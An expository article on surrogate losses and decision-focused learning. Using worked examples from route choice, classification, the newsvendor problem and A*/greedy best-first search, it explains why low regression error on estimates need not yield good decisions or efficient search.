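# Surrogate loss and task performance: why a well-fitted estimate can lead to bad decisions

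## What is being trained, and what is it for?

In machine learning, a surrogate loss is a quantity that a training procedure minimises because the quantity of real interest is too hard to minimise directly. The difference matters a great deal when a learned model only supplies numbers to another program. A route planner needs travel times, a portfolio optimiser needs expected returns, and a puzzle solver needs an estimate of how many moves remain. Engineers usually fit such models by regression, adjusting them until their outputs are close to known target values. Users judge the system by something else, such as how long the journey took. More accurate estimates often lead to better decisions, but researchers in operations research and heuristic search have found cases where they do not.

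The *estimator* is the learned function. A fixed procedure (a search, an optimiser or a planner) uses its output to reach a decision. The *downstream task* is the decision or search that uses the estimate, judged by its own measure, such as the decision's cost, the amount of searching it took or how often the system succeeds.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, give vehicle routing as an example. A model predicts the travel time on every road from traffic, weather and the date, and a solver then computes routes from those predictions. The travel-time model is usually trained without the solver. This is called *two-stage training*, in which an estimator is fitted first and its output is then passed to an optimiser. According to the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), this approach assumes that accurate predictions will lead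 to good decisions.

### Two routes

Suppose a driver must choose between two routes that actually take 10 and 11 minutes. One estimator predicts 10.6 minutes for the faster route and 10.4 for the slower one. Another predicts 20 and 30, respectively. With either estimator, the driver takes the route with the lower estimate.

A *regression loss* measures the numerical distance between estimates and target values. The usual choice is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences. If the target values for two routes are 10 and 11, estimates of 10.6 and 10.4 give an MSE of (0.6² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.36. Estimates of 20 and 30 give (10² + 19²)/2 = 230.5, more than six hundred times as large. Yet a driver who takes the route with the lower estimate ends up on the better route with the second pair of estimates and on the worse route with the first.

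*Regret* captures the difference. It is how much worse the chosen decision is than the best available one, measured by the true objective. Mandi and colleagues write it as

regret = f(x*(ĉ), c) − f(x*(c), c)

Here c denotes the true costs, ĉ the estimated costs, x*(·) the decision the optimiser returns for given costs, and f(x, c) the true cost of decision x. The estimates affect regret only through the decision they produce. The close pair has a regret of 11 − 10 = 1, and the wild pair has 0. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the decision is optimal. If the unknown quantities also affect which decisions are possible, the chosen decision may turn out to be impossible to carry out. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) therefore applies a correction rule to the decision and computes regret on the corrected version.

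Such a large error does no harm because the choice depends only on the gap between the two estimates, and that gap still favors the right route. The error in a pair of estimates splits into a part common to both routes and a part that changes the gap. With estimates of 20 and 30, the common part is an overestimate of 14.5, which accounts for 210.25 of the MSE of 230.5. The remaining 20.25 comes from widening the true gap of 1 to 10, which makes the right choice more secure. With 10.6 and 10.4, there is no common part, and the whole MSE of 0.36 comes from changing the gap from 1 to −0.2, which reverses the order. No pair of estimates with an MSE below 0.25 can reverse these two routes. Above that, the MSE alone does not determine whether the order is reversed.

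*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) generalizes this split. It derives the gradient of regret from the gradient of the MSE by removing the components of the error that don't affect the decision. On this view, accuracy and decision quality don't conflict, but the MSE also counts those components.

The same thing happens with ordinary fitted lines, not just with an unrealistic estimator that outputs 20 and 30. Elmachtoub and Grigas generated 20 data points for a choice between two roads, where the cost of each road is a curved function of a single feature x, and fitted a straight line to each road's costs. The least-squares lines follow the points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the more expensive road for a range of x. Lines chosen to minimise regret are far from the data but lead to the right choice at all 20 points,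 which only requires that they cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9.

Liu (2026), a tutorial also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives a similar example where one route has a fixed cost of 1 and the other's cost depends on x. The better-fitting line puts the switch between routes at x = 4, but it should be near x = 1. Observations far above 4, where the choice is already obvious, improve the fit, but the ones that would improve the decision are near 1.

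### Two senses of "surrogate"

In learning theory, "surrogate" has a narrow sense that comes from classification. A classifier outputs a score f, whose sign predicts a label y of +1 or −1. The 0–1 error is 1 if the sign is wrong and 0 if it is right. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) explain in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimising the average 0–1 error directly is computationally intractable for many classes of function. A small change in the score doesn't change the error unless the sign flips, so there is no slope for a training algorithm to follow. Practitioners minimise a convex surrogate instead. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), and logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)). Zhong (2025) observes in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that most learning algorithms train on one loss while another defines the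 task.

Bartlett and colleagues call a surrogate loss classification-calibrated if, wherever one label is more likely than the other, forcing the score to have the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable expected loss. Hinge and logistic loss both meet this condition. If the learner can choose any function, pushing the expected value of such a loss towards its minimum also pushes the 0–1 error towards its minimum.

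In the wider sense, a surrogate loss is any training loss that stands in for the quality of a downstream decision. Wang and Hasuike (2026) use the term this way in *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets*, where they apply it to the MSE between predicted and realised parameters, such as asset returns. The MSE stands in for the quality of the investor's portfolio. It is a looser substitute than the hinge loss, because its formula stays the same whatever constraints or transaction fees the portfolio problem has. Whether it is a good substitute depends on the task. *OMGPT* (2025) reserves the term "surrogate property" for cases where regret is guaranteed to be at most a constant times the prediction loss. The wider sense applies to learned estimators in general.

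The two senses coincide when classification is written as a small optimisation problem, as Elmachtoub and Grigas show. Let the decision be a number w between −½ and +½, with cost c·w, where c is either +1 or −1. The cost is lowest at the end of the interval whose sign is opposite to that of c. If an estimate of c has the right sign, the optimiser chooses that end and the regret is 0. If the sign is wrong, it chooses the other end and the regret is ½ − (−½) = 1. Regret here therefore equals the 0–1 error, and their convex substitute for regret becomes the hinge loss, up to a rescaling of the estimate.

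This also explains why people do not simply train on regret. In the driver's problem, regret is 0 on one side of the line where the two estimates are equal and 1 on the other. It is flat except for the jump at that line, so it causes the same trouble for training as the 0–1 error.

### How a search uses an estimate

Graph search is a harder case than the two routes because the procedure calls the estimator many times before it returns a path. A graph consists of *states* joined by *edges*, and each edge has a cost. For a Rubik's cube, the states are the arrangements of the coloured squares and the edges are turns. The problem is to find a path with a low total cost from a start state to a goal. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) lists applications of learned estimators to puzzles, chemical reaction mechanisms,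 quantum algorithm compilation and cryptography.

The cost of the path found so far from the start to a state s is g(s). The *cost-to-go*, h*(s), is the true cost of the lowest-cost path from s to a goal. Nobody knows h* in advance, so the search relies on a *heuristic* h(s), a function that scores states and in the standard case estimates h*(s). The search *expands* a state by generating its successors, the states one edge away, and the number of expansions measures the search effort. The *open list* holds the states generated but not yet expanded.

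A* search, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), works as follows:

1. Put the start state on the open list, with g = 0.
2. Take from the open list the state with the lowest f = g + h.
3. If it is a goal, stop and return the path that led to it.
4. Otherwise expand it. Work out g for each successor and put the successor on the open list. If the search has met that state before, keep the cheaper of the two ways of reaching it. Go back to step 2.

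Greedy best-first search (GBFS) follows the same steps but takes the state with the lowest h, ignoring the cost already paid.

*Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2023) gives a graph of five states on which the two searches give different results. The start is A and the goal is E. One path, A–B–E, has edge costs of 8 and 3, which total 11. The other, A–C–D–E, has edge costs of 2, 4 and 4, which total 10. The exact costs-to-go are 10 for A, 3 for B, 8 for C, 4 for D and 0 for E. Suppose the heuristic has learned all five values perfectly.

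A* expands A and puts B and C on the open list. B has f = 8 + 3 = 11 and C has f = 2 + 8 = 10, so A* expands C. This adds D with f = 6 + 4 = 10, which A* expands next. It then selects E, with f = 10, and stops, having expanded three states and found the path that costs 10. GBFS also begins by expanding A, but it compares only h, which is 3 for B and 8 for C, so it expands B. This adds E with h = 0, and GBFS stops with the path that costs 11.

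The regression loss is zero for both searches, but GBFS still has a regret of 1. Mandi and colleagues point out that zero prediction loss always implies zero task loss, but this applies to an optimiser that finds the best decision once it has the true parameters. GBFS is not such an optimiser, because it ignores part of the cost. It does better than A* on search effort, however, expanding two states rather than three. Whether the estimator is good therefore depends on both the search procedure and the measure of performance.

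Exact h* values are useful to A* because with them it expands only states on optimal paths. With these values, f(s) = g(s) + h*(s) is the cost of the best complete path that continues from the route already found to s. This equals the optimal cost, here 10, if s was reached along an optimal path, and is higher otherwise. Until A* finishes, the open list always contains some state reached along an optimal path, so a state with a higher f never reaches the front. According to Chrestien and colleagues, most work on learned heuristics fits h* by regression because h* is the optimal heuristic for A* and many related searches.

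The targets are often estimates too. Agostinelli describes a training method that needs no solved examples. A state's target is the smallest sum, over its successors, of the edge cost and the network's current estimate for that successor. On the five-state graph, the target for A would be the smaller of 8 + h(B) and 2 + h(C). Training minimises the squared difference between the network's estimates and these targets, and A* or a variant then uses the trained network as its heuristic.

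The argument for h* covers the case of zero error. It does not follow that, of two imperfect heuristics, the one with the lower MSE makes for the better search. Running the two searches on the same five states with different heuristics gives these results:

| Search | Heuristic | MSE over the five states | Cost of path found | States expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | exact h* | 0 | 10 | 3 |
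| A* | h*, but 1.5 too low at B | 0.45 | 10 | 4 |
| A* | h*, but 1.5 too high at C | 0.45 | 11 | 2 |
| A* | 0 everywhere | 37.8 | 10 | 4 |
| GBFS | exact h* | 0 | 11 | 2 |

An error of 1.5 at B makes A* expand one extra node, while an error of the same size at C makes it miss the optimal path. A heuristic of 0 everywhere, which contains no information, does exactly as well as the one with an MSE of 0.45 from its error at B. The error at C is worse because it makes the heuristic overestimate the true cost-to-go. A heuristic that never does so is *admissible*, and Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* with an admissible heuristic always finds a cheapest path. Squared error is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size. The differences are slight on a graph this small, and a heuristic of 0 would be hopeless on a Rubik's cube.

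This arrangement can fail in several separate ways. The training target can be wrong for the search procedure, as exact h* is for GBFS when performance is measured by path cost. The errors can be small on average but occur where they change the decision, as with the estimates 10.6 and 10.4. The search can reach states unlike those in the training data because, as Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025) note in *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, it favours states with low estimates, while training states often come from random sampling. Many states can tie on g + h, and even exact values then give A* no basis for choosing among them. Finally, an optimiser that picks the options with the lowest estimated cost will tend to select those whose costs are underestimated. This can be compared to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it.

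## When does a small regression error guarantee a good decision?

For one broad class of problems, accurate estimates guarantee good decisions. The total cost must be linear, meaning it is a sum of unit costs, each multiplied by an amount the decision-maker chooses. The set of allowed decisions must be known in advance, and every amount must be bounded. Choosing a route meets these conditions. Each road has a travel time, and a decision assigns 1 to every road on the route and 0 to all others. Liu also lists matching, ranking and maximum-flow problems.

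### A bound on regret

Let c be the vector of true unit costs, ĉ the vector of estimates and w a decision, so that the total cost is c·w, the sum of the products. Let w*(ĉ) be the decision that would be cheapest if the estimates were correct. The length of a vector, ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The diameter of the set of allowed decisions is the greatest distance between any two of them. Then

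regret ≤ diameter × ‖ĉ − c‖

Liu proves this in a few lines:

1. By definition, regret = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c) = c·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)).
2. Since c = (c − ĉ) + ĉ, this equals (c − ĉ)·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)) + ĉ·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)).
3. The second term is never positive, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the estimates. Dropping it leaves regret ≤ (c − ĉ)·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ × ‖w*(ĉ) − w*(c)‖.
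5. The distance between two allowed decisions is at most the diameter.

The driver estimates 10.6 and 10.4 minutes for routes that really take 10 and 11, so he picks the slower route and his regret is 1 minute. The two decisions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart and the error has length 0.6√2. The bound is the product of these, 1.2 minutes. It exceeds the regret by 0.2 because step 3 dropped a term, the margin by which the wrong route looked better. With estimates of 20 and 30, the bound is about 30.4 minutes, but the regret is 0 because the driver picks the faster route.

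The bound depends on the total error, while the MSE is an average, so on a large problem a small MSE can still allow a large loss. Suppose a network has 10,000 roads and no route uses more than 50. The best route has 50 roads of 5 minutes each, and a rival route has 50 other roads of 7 minutes each. The estimates are slightly more than a minute too high on every road of the best route, slightly more than a minute too low on every road of the rival, and exact on the remaining 9,900. The MSE is then just over 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of six seconds per road. Yet the driver takes the rival route and loses 100 minutes. This is about the largest loss the bound allows, because the error and the difference between the two routes each have a length of about 10, and the product of these lengths is about 100.

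Limiting the largest error gives a better guarantee here. The bound also holds for other pairs of norms, so the regret is at most the largest error on any road times the number of roads on which the two routes differ. If every estimate is within six seconds (0.1 minutes) of the truth and the routes differ on 100 roads, the regret is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10 minutes.

So far the true costs have been fixed numbers, but travel times vary even between days with the same weather and traffic reports. With a linear objective, the expected cost of a decision is E[c·w] = E[c]·w, so only the mean of each unit cost matters. The mean is also the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) give the corresponding bound in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*. If every allowed decision vector has length at most B, the average regret is at most 2B times the average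 distance between the estimates and the true conditional means. They measure regret against the best decision possible given the features.

Even perfect estimates of the mean costs leave some regret relative to the best decision in hindsight. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes and the other takes 9 or 13, equally often. The means are 10 and 11, so the driver takes the first route, but on half of all days the second would have been a minute faster. The hindsight regret averages 0.5 minutes, and only more informative features could reduce it. Liu shows that the expected hindsight regret of any estimate is the regret that remains with perfect estimates plus the regret computed as if the mean costs were the true ones. A small regression error limits only the second part.

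### Why good decisions do not require accurate estimates

Estimates that are correct everywhere give zero excess regret, but inaccurate estimates can too, as the estimates of 20 and 30 showed. Suppose a firm can accept or reject each of two projects, and an estimator predicts each project's net cost, which is negative if the project makes money. The firm should accept the projects with a negative net cost and reject the others. If the true net costs are −4 and 1, it should accept only the first.

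| Predicted net costs | MSE | Projects accepted | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 1 | 0 | first | 0 |
| −40 and 10 | 688.5 | first | 0 |
| −0.4 and 0.1 | 6.9 | first | 0 |
| −4 and 0.01 | 0.49 | first | 0 |
| −4 and −0.01 | 0.51 | both | 1 |

Each pair of net costs is a point in a plane, and the firm's best decision depends only on which quadrant contains the point. Similarly, in any linear problem whose allowed decisions form a polyhedron (a region with flat sides), the space of cost vectors divides into *normal cones*, one for each corner. All the vectors in a cone share that corner as a best decision. A prediction causes no loss if it lies in the same cone as the true cost vector. If it crosses into another cone, the decision switches to that cone's corner.

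Several properties of regret, which Liu calls the decision loss, follow from this geometry. Multiplying a prediction by a positive number never changes the regret, because the prediction stays in its cone. Adding a positive constant to every estimate doesn't affect the choice between two routes with one estimate each, but it can turn a project's predicted net cost from negative to positive, and in a road network it favors routes with fewer roads. Regret is also asymmetric, since swapping the prediction and the truth can change it but leaves the squared error the same. If the firm predicts −4 and −0.01 when the truth is −4 and 1, it accepts both projects and loses 1. If it predicts −4 and 1 when the truth is −4 and −0.01, it passes up a gain of 0.01.

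Regret is piecewise constant in the prediction, as in the driver's problem, but Liu proves that moving a prediction farther from the truth in a fixed direction never reduces regret. So a larger error can lead to a better decision than a smaller one only if the two errors point in different directions.

A definition of regret has to specify which decision is chosen when several have the same predicted cost. If an estimator predicts 0 for every unit cost, all decisions are tied, and a definition that assumed the best one was chosen would score this useless prediction as perfect. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume that the optimiser picks the worst of the tied decisions.

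A prediction error cannot change the decision if it is smaller than the distance from the true costs to the nearest boundary between cones. To calculate this distance, each rival decision's extra cost is divided by its distance from the best decision, and the smallest ratio is the answer. For the firm, accepting both projects costs 1 more than accepting only the first, and these two decisions are a distance of 1 apart, so the ratio is 1. The other rivals have larger ratios, so any prediction within a distance of 1 of the true costs gives the right decision and zero regret. Liu applies the same test to predictions. If all the plausible cost vectors around a prediction lie in one cone, more data for that case may improve the estimate but cannot change the decision.

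A tiny error that crosses a boundary changes the decision completely, but it can cause only a small loss, because the options on either side of the boundary are almost equally good. If the second project really had a net cost of 0.01, a prediction of −0.01 would make the firm accept it and lose only 0.01. The large losses in the table and in the road network come from large errors in the few places that affect the decision.

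### Classification as the simplest case

Classification is an example of a linear problem with a single number to choose. If the label is coded as 0 or 1, its mean for a given input is η, the true probability of a 1, so a regression on the labels estimates η. A *plug-in classifier* predicts 1 if the estimate η̂ is at least ½ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose η is 0.6. Predicting 1 is wrong 40% of the time and predicting 0 is wrong 60% of the time, so the wrong choice costs an extra 0.2. In general it costs |2η − 1|, twice the distance from η to ½. The classifier makes the wrong choice only if η̂ and η are on opposite sides of ½, and then η̂ is at least as far from η as ½ is. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound that Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) start from in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*:

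excess error ≤ 2 × average of |η̂ − η|

The excess error is the classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible one, and it is at most twice the average absolute error of the probability estimates. If the true probability η is 0.6, an estimate of 0.45 has an excess error of 0.2, and the bound is 0.3. An estimate of 0.99 is much less accurate but leads to the right prediction, so its excess error is 0, while the bound is 0.78. The average absolute error is never larger than the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), so a small MSE against the true probabilities guarantees a small excess error.

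The bound is usually pessimistic. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that few inputs have a probability close to ½. Specifically, the share of inputs within a distance t of ½, excluding ½ itself, is at most a constant times t^α, so a larger α means fewer borderline cases. Mistakes on borderline inputs add little excess error, and this assumption makes them rare. Mistakes elsewhere require a large estimation error. Under this assumption, they construct plug-in classifiers whose excess error falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Earlier work had suggested that 1/n was the best achievable rate.

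Hu and colleagues extend the argument to linear problems in general and give a simple example. A feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the decision z must be between −1 and 1, and the expected cost is xz. The best decision is z = 1 for negative x and z = −1 for positive x. Suppose an estimator predicts x − 0.1 instead of x. The decision is wrong only for x between 0 and 0.1, where the expected costs of the two options differ by at most 0.2. The average regret is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, while the general bound gives 0.2. Halving the estimator's error would halve the bound but cut the actual regret to a quarter.

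### What consistency of a surrogate means

A surrogate loss is *consistent* with a task if minimising its expected value also minimises the expected task loss. Classification-calibrated losses have this property for the 0–1 error, as noted earlier, and Bartlett and colleagues proved that no others do. They also gave a rate of exchange between the two losses:

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss

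Both quantities are measured from their lowest possible values, and ψ is an increasing function that depends on the surrogate. If the excess surrogate loss is small, scores can have the wrong sign only on a few inputs or on inputs where both labels are almost equally likely.

For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, and for the truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − yf)², ψ(θ) = θ². An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 0.01 with the hinge loss and at most 0.1 with the squared loss. With the squared loss, halving the guaranteed error requires a fourfold reduction in the excess loss. These bounds alone don't show which loss is better, because reaching an excess loss of 0.01 may be harder with one than with the other. Bartlett and colleagues also show that no better ψ holds for every distribution of the data.

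A convex loss is calibrated only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at a score of 0. Bartlett and colleagues consider a loss that looks sensible but fails this condition. It equals e^(−2yf) when the score has the wrong sign and e^(−yf) when it has the right one. It is convex and always decreases as the score moves toward the correct label, but it has a kink at 0. For any input whose probability of a positive label is between ⅓ and ⅔, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly 0. That score doesn't show which label is more likely, so more data would not help, because it would only bring the scores closer to 0.

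These results rest on strong assumptions. Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: a finite sample, a limited set of functions, and the use of a surrogate in place of the true loss. To isolate the effect of the surrogate, they assume unlimited data and let the learner choose any measurable function. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) note in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* that consistency therefore requires a set of classifiers rich enough to contain a best one.

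The inequality still holds for a restricted set of functions, but it may be uninformative. The excess surrogate loss then includes the gap between the best function in the set and the best function overall, which more data does not close. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) notes the same weakness when the best classifier lies outside the set, and adds that the bounds remain informative if this gap is zero or controlled.

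The same applies to squared error in linear decision problems. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that the mean cost vector minimises both expected squared error and expected regret, provided that one decision is strictly best for that vector. Least squares is therefore consistent with regret. They add that this holds only with full information and no misspecification, meaning that the set of candidate models contains the true relationship. The straight lines fitted to curved road costs are misspecified.

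### When the mean is the wrong target

A regression can also succeed completely and still lead to a bad decision, because its target is wrong. The standard example is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 100, each unit costs 1 to order, and each unit of unmet demand costs 4. For an order of q units, the expected cost is

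q + 4 × (100 − q)²/200 = q + (100 − q)²/50

The best estimate of demand under squared error is the mean, 50. If an optimiser treats demand as certain to be 50, it orders 50 units, since any more would go unsold and any fewer would lose sales. The expected cost of that order is 50 + 50 = 100. Ordering 75 units gives the lowest possible expected cost, 75 + 12.5 = 87.5.

One more unit costs 1 and saves 4 if demand exceeds the stock, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of this is above ¼. In general, with an ordering cost c and a lost-sale cost p, the best order is the quantile of demand at (p − c)/p, which here is the 75th percentile, or 75 units. *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) therefore calls forecasting mean demand "fundamentally inconsistent" for this problem.

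More data or model capacity would not help, because a perfect regression model predicts 50. An estimator that predicts 75 has an expected squared error of 1,458, against 833 for the mean, but it saves 12.5 per order. The bound on regret does not apply, because the cost is not linear in demand. If demand were exactly 50, an order of 50 would lose no sales, but under the real distribution it loses 12.5 sales on average.

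The problem is the squared error, not regression itself. Compared with a seller who knows demand in advance, this seller loses 1 for each excess unit ordered and 3 for each unit short, because a lost sale costs 4 but saves the ordering cost of 1. If a regression penalises each unit of overestimate by 1 and each unit of underestimate by 3, its loss equals the seller's regret in hindsight, and its target is the 75th percentile of demand. If a lost sale cost 2 instead of 4, the two penalties would be equal and the target would be the median, which for this distribution is also the mean.

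### When no single estimate is enough

Liu sorts problems by where the uncertain quantity enters:

| Uncertain quantity | Does predicting its mean suffice? |
|---|---|
| Unit costs of a decision made in advance, with known constraints | Yes |
| Unit costs of a later decision, made once they are known | Not in general |
| Limits in the constraints, such as the demand that sales cannot exceed | Not in general |
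| A quantity that enters the objective nonlinearly | Not in general |

The second row may be surprising, since the objective is still linear. In the earlier example, one route always takes 10 minutes and the other takes 9 or 13. Suppose the driver learns the day's traffic before setting off but can use the second route only with a pass, bought in advance at a price equivalent to 0.3 minutes. The pass seems worthless if the driver compares only the mean times of 10 and 11 minutes. But it saves a minute on half of all days, or 0.5 minutes on average, so the driver should buy it. The pass is valuable because it lets the driver choose a route after learning the traffic, which a calculation with fixed travel times ignores.

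In the newsvendor problem, another statistic could replace the mean, but some problems have no such statistic. Er and Liu (2025) give an example in *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation*, with two types of customer and three kinds of resource. Two of the resources are cheap, but each can serve only one type of customer. The third costs more and can serve either. Demand is three customers of the first type or three of the second, with equal probability, and turning a customer away costs 30 or 32, depending on the type.

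The best plan is to buy three units of the flexible resource for a total of 18, which covers both cases. If the optimiser is given a fixed pair of numbers in place of the uncertain demand, it never buys the flexible resource, because serving each type with its own resource is always cheaper when both numbers are known. The best point estimate is three customers of each type, which leads to a plan that costs 27. The mean, 1.5 of each, leads to an average total cost of 60, with 13.5 spent on resources and 46.5 lost by turning away half of the customers.

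Er and Liu derive conditions on the costs and connections of such a network under which some point estimate always gives the best plan. Where these conditions fail, the planner may need the distribution of demand, including how the demands of different customers vary together. Predicting the mean is safer in large systems. If expected demand grows while its variance stays bounded, the plan based on the mean approaches the best one, which helps explain why planners of call centers and hospitals often plan with the mean.

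## Why can a heuristic with zero training loss still mislead a search?

Regret bounds for linear problems account for the error in every unit cost. The training loss of a learned heuristic is usually less complete, because it covers only the states in the training data, while a search may use the heuristic's values at many other states.

### Learning from solved problems

To train a heuristic, researchers often run an existing solver on small problems and keep the optimal *plans*, the sequences of actions that best lead from the start to a goal. Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, obtained such plans for typical training problems within seconds.

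An optimal plan supplies the labels for all of its own states, because the cost-to-go of a state on the plan is the total cost of the remaining actions. If there were a cheaper way to finish from that state, the plan would not be optimal. A plan of four steps that cost 1 each therefore yields five training examples, with the values 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Training then minimises

Σ (h(s) − h*(s))², summed over the states s on the optimal plans

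According to Chrestien and colleagues, most work that learns cost-to-go from solved problems uses this loss. If the loss reaches zero, the heuristic is exact at every state on the training plans, but it can have any value at other states because they do not appear in the sum.

The search uses the heuristic's values for off-plan states right away. When it expands a state on the plan, it adds all the successors to the open list, and usually only one of them is on the plan. GBFS then leaves the plan if any other state on the open list has a lower h. Chrestien and colleagues conclude that a search can be arbitrarily inefficient at zero loss if the states off the plan have lower values than every state on it. A weaker condition can also mislead GBFS, since an off-plan state only has to have a lower h than the plan state currently on the open list.

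Chen and Thiébaux (2024), in *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning*, illustrate this with two heuristics for the same small problem. The first has zero squared error on the optimal plan, while the second has zero ranking loss, which also covers the neighbours of the plan states. Greedy best-first search finds a plan in linear time with the second heuristic but not with the first.

### An example with 2,047 useless states

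Suppose the optimal plan has the four steps above, and the heuristic has learned the values 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 perfectly. The start also has one successor off the plan, which is the root of a complete binary tree of depth 10. None of the tree's 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 states leads to the goal, but the heuristic gives them all the value 0.

GBFS expands the start, which puts the next plan state (h = 3) and the root of the tree (h = 0) on the open list. It expands the root next. The root's successors also have h = 0, so GBFS expands all 2,047 tree states before it takes the first step of the plan.

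A* does better because it adds the path cost so far to the heuristic. Every plan state has f = 4. A tree state at depth d below the root has f = 1 + d, so only the 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 states at depths 0, 1 and 2 have a lower f than the plan. The eight states at depth 3 tie with the plan, so A* may expand some of them too.

This protection depends on the plan being short and the tree values not being too low:

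| Plan length | Heuristic values in the tree | Tree states GBFS expands | Tree states A* expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 everywhere | 2,047 | 7, or up to 15 with ties |
| 12 | 0 everywhere | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| 4 | −8 everywhere | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| 4 | 3.5 at the root, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

The training loss is zero in all four rows. In the last row, both searches reach the goal without entering the tree, although 2,046 of the tree's values are as wrong as before. Whether the searches enter the tree depends only on the value at its root, which has to be above 3 to keep them out.

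A heuristic can plausibly assign low values to dead ends absent from its training data. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. A box in a corner one square from its target looks almost in place, but the player can never move it again. A model trained only on successful plans may have learned that boxes near their targets mean a low cost-to-go, which was true in all its training examples.

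### Why this differs from overfitting

An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data of the same kind, so researchers check for overfitting by measuring the error on held-out examples. But if those examples are also states on optimal plans, the heuristic can be exact on all of them and still send the search into the tree. Adding more plans of the same kind would make the estimate of the held-out error more precise, but the data would still contain no states from the tree.

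The error that matters is at the states the search visits, and those states depend on the heuristic. If the root's value is 3.5, the search never reaches the rest of the tree, whereas if it is 0, GBFS visits all of it. So no fixed set of test states is right for every heuristic.

Chen tested 1,152 model configurations on 900 problems from ten families, for a total of more than a million planning runs, each limited to one minute. Chen found no correlation that was both strong and statistically significant between any training metric and *coverage*, the share of test problems solved. For the three regression methods, the confidence intervals for the correlation between training score and coverage all lay within about 0.1 of zero.

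This is good evidence that the training score predicts search performance poorly, but it does not identify the cause. Chen points to the trade-off between bias and variance, the usual explanation for overfitting. Slow heuristics also solve fewer problems in a minute, however accurate they are. For the ranking methods in the study, training score did not correlate strongly with search performance either.

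A practical response is to choose between trained models by running them. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) rank saved versions of a model by how many validation problems they solve. They break ties by the total number of steps, and use the root mean squared error only if a tie remains.

### Labelling states off the plan

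The most direct remedy is to add the missing states to the training data. In the example, one correct label at the root of the tree would be enough. But a plan doesn't give the cost-to-go of the states beside it, so the solver has to run again from each of those states. Chrestien and colleagues note that this is equivalent to adding new problems with the same goal and different starts, and that it greatly increases the work of building the training set. A state can also have a huge number of neighbours. Aichmüller and colleagues mention a test problem with 46,703,541 possible actions in its initial state, though training problems are much smaller.

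Bettker, Minini and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning*, looked for ways to generate samples with less computation. In controlled experiments with GBFS on small state spaces, they found that the quality of a learned heuristic depended mainly on how they chose the states and how close the labels were to h*. Even perfect labels did not produce a good heuristic if the states were badly spread over the state space.

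The paper's method works backwards from the goal. It collects the states near the goal systematically, then takes random walks outward from the edge of that region. It labels each state with the number of steps back to the goal. This number can be too high because a random walk may take a detour, so the method limits the length of the walks and improves the labels by comparing samples of the same or neighbouring states. With these changes, GBFS had more than 30% higher average coverage than with a baseline learned heuristic.

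However, backward walks only reach states that have a path to the goal, so they never produce a dead end like the tree in the example.

### What value should a dead end have?

The true cost-to-go of a dead end is infinite. A regression cannot use an infinite target because the squared error and its gradient, the slope that training follows, would also be infinite. Chrestien and colleagues explain that researchers use a large number instead, but that too large a number can make training unstable.

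Suppose a dead end is given a substitute value of 1,000 and the heuristic h currently outputs 0 for it. The derivative of the squared error (h − 1,000)² with respect to h is then −2,000. For a state on the plan whose value is wrong by 1, the derivative has a magnitude of only 2. The dead end therefore has a thousand times as much influence on that training step, and correcting its value may make the values on the plan less accurate.

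A smaller substitute avoids this. Bettker and colleagues describe a method by O'Toole and others that adds randomly generated states to the training set and labels them with the highest value in the set plus one. This substantially increased coverage. In the example, the label would be 4 + 1 = 5, which is high enough to keep both searches out of the tree. But a label that is safe for small training problems can be too low for larger ones. If a plan has 12 steps, the first state after the start has a value of 11, and a dead end with a value of 5 would again look better.

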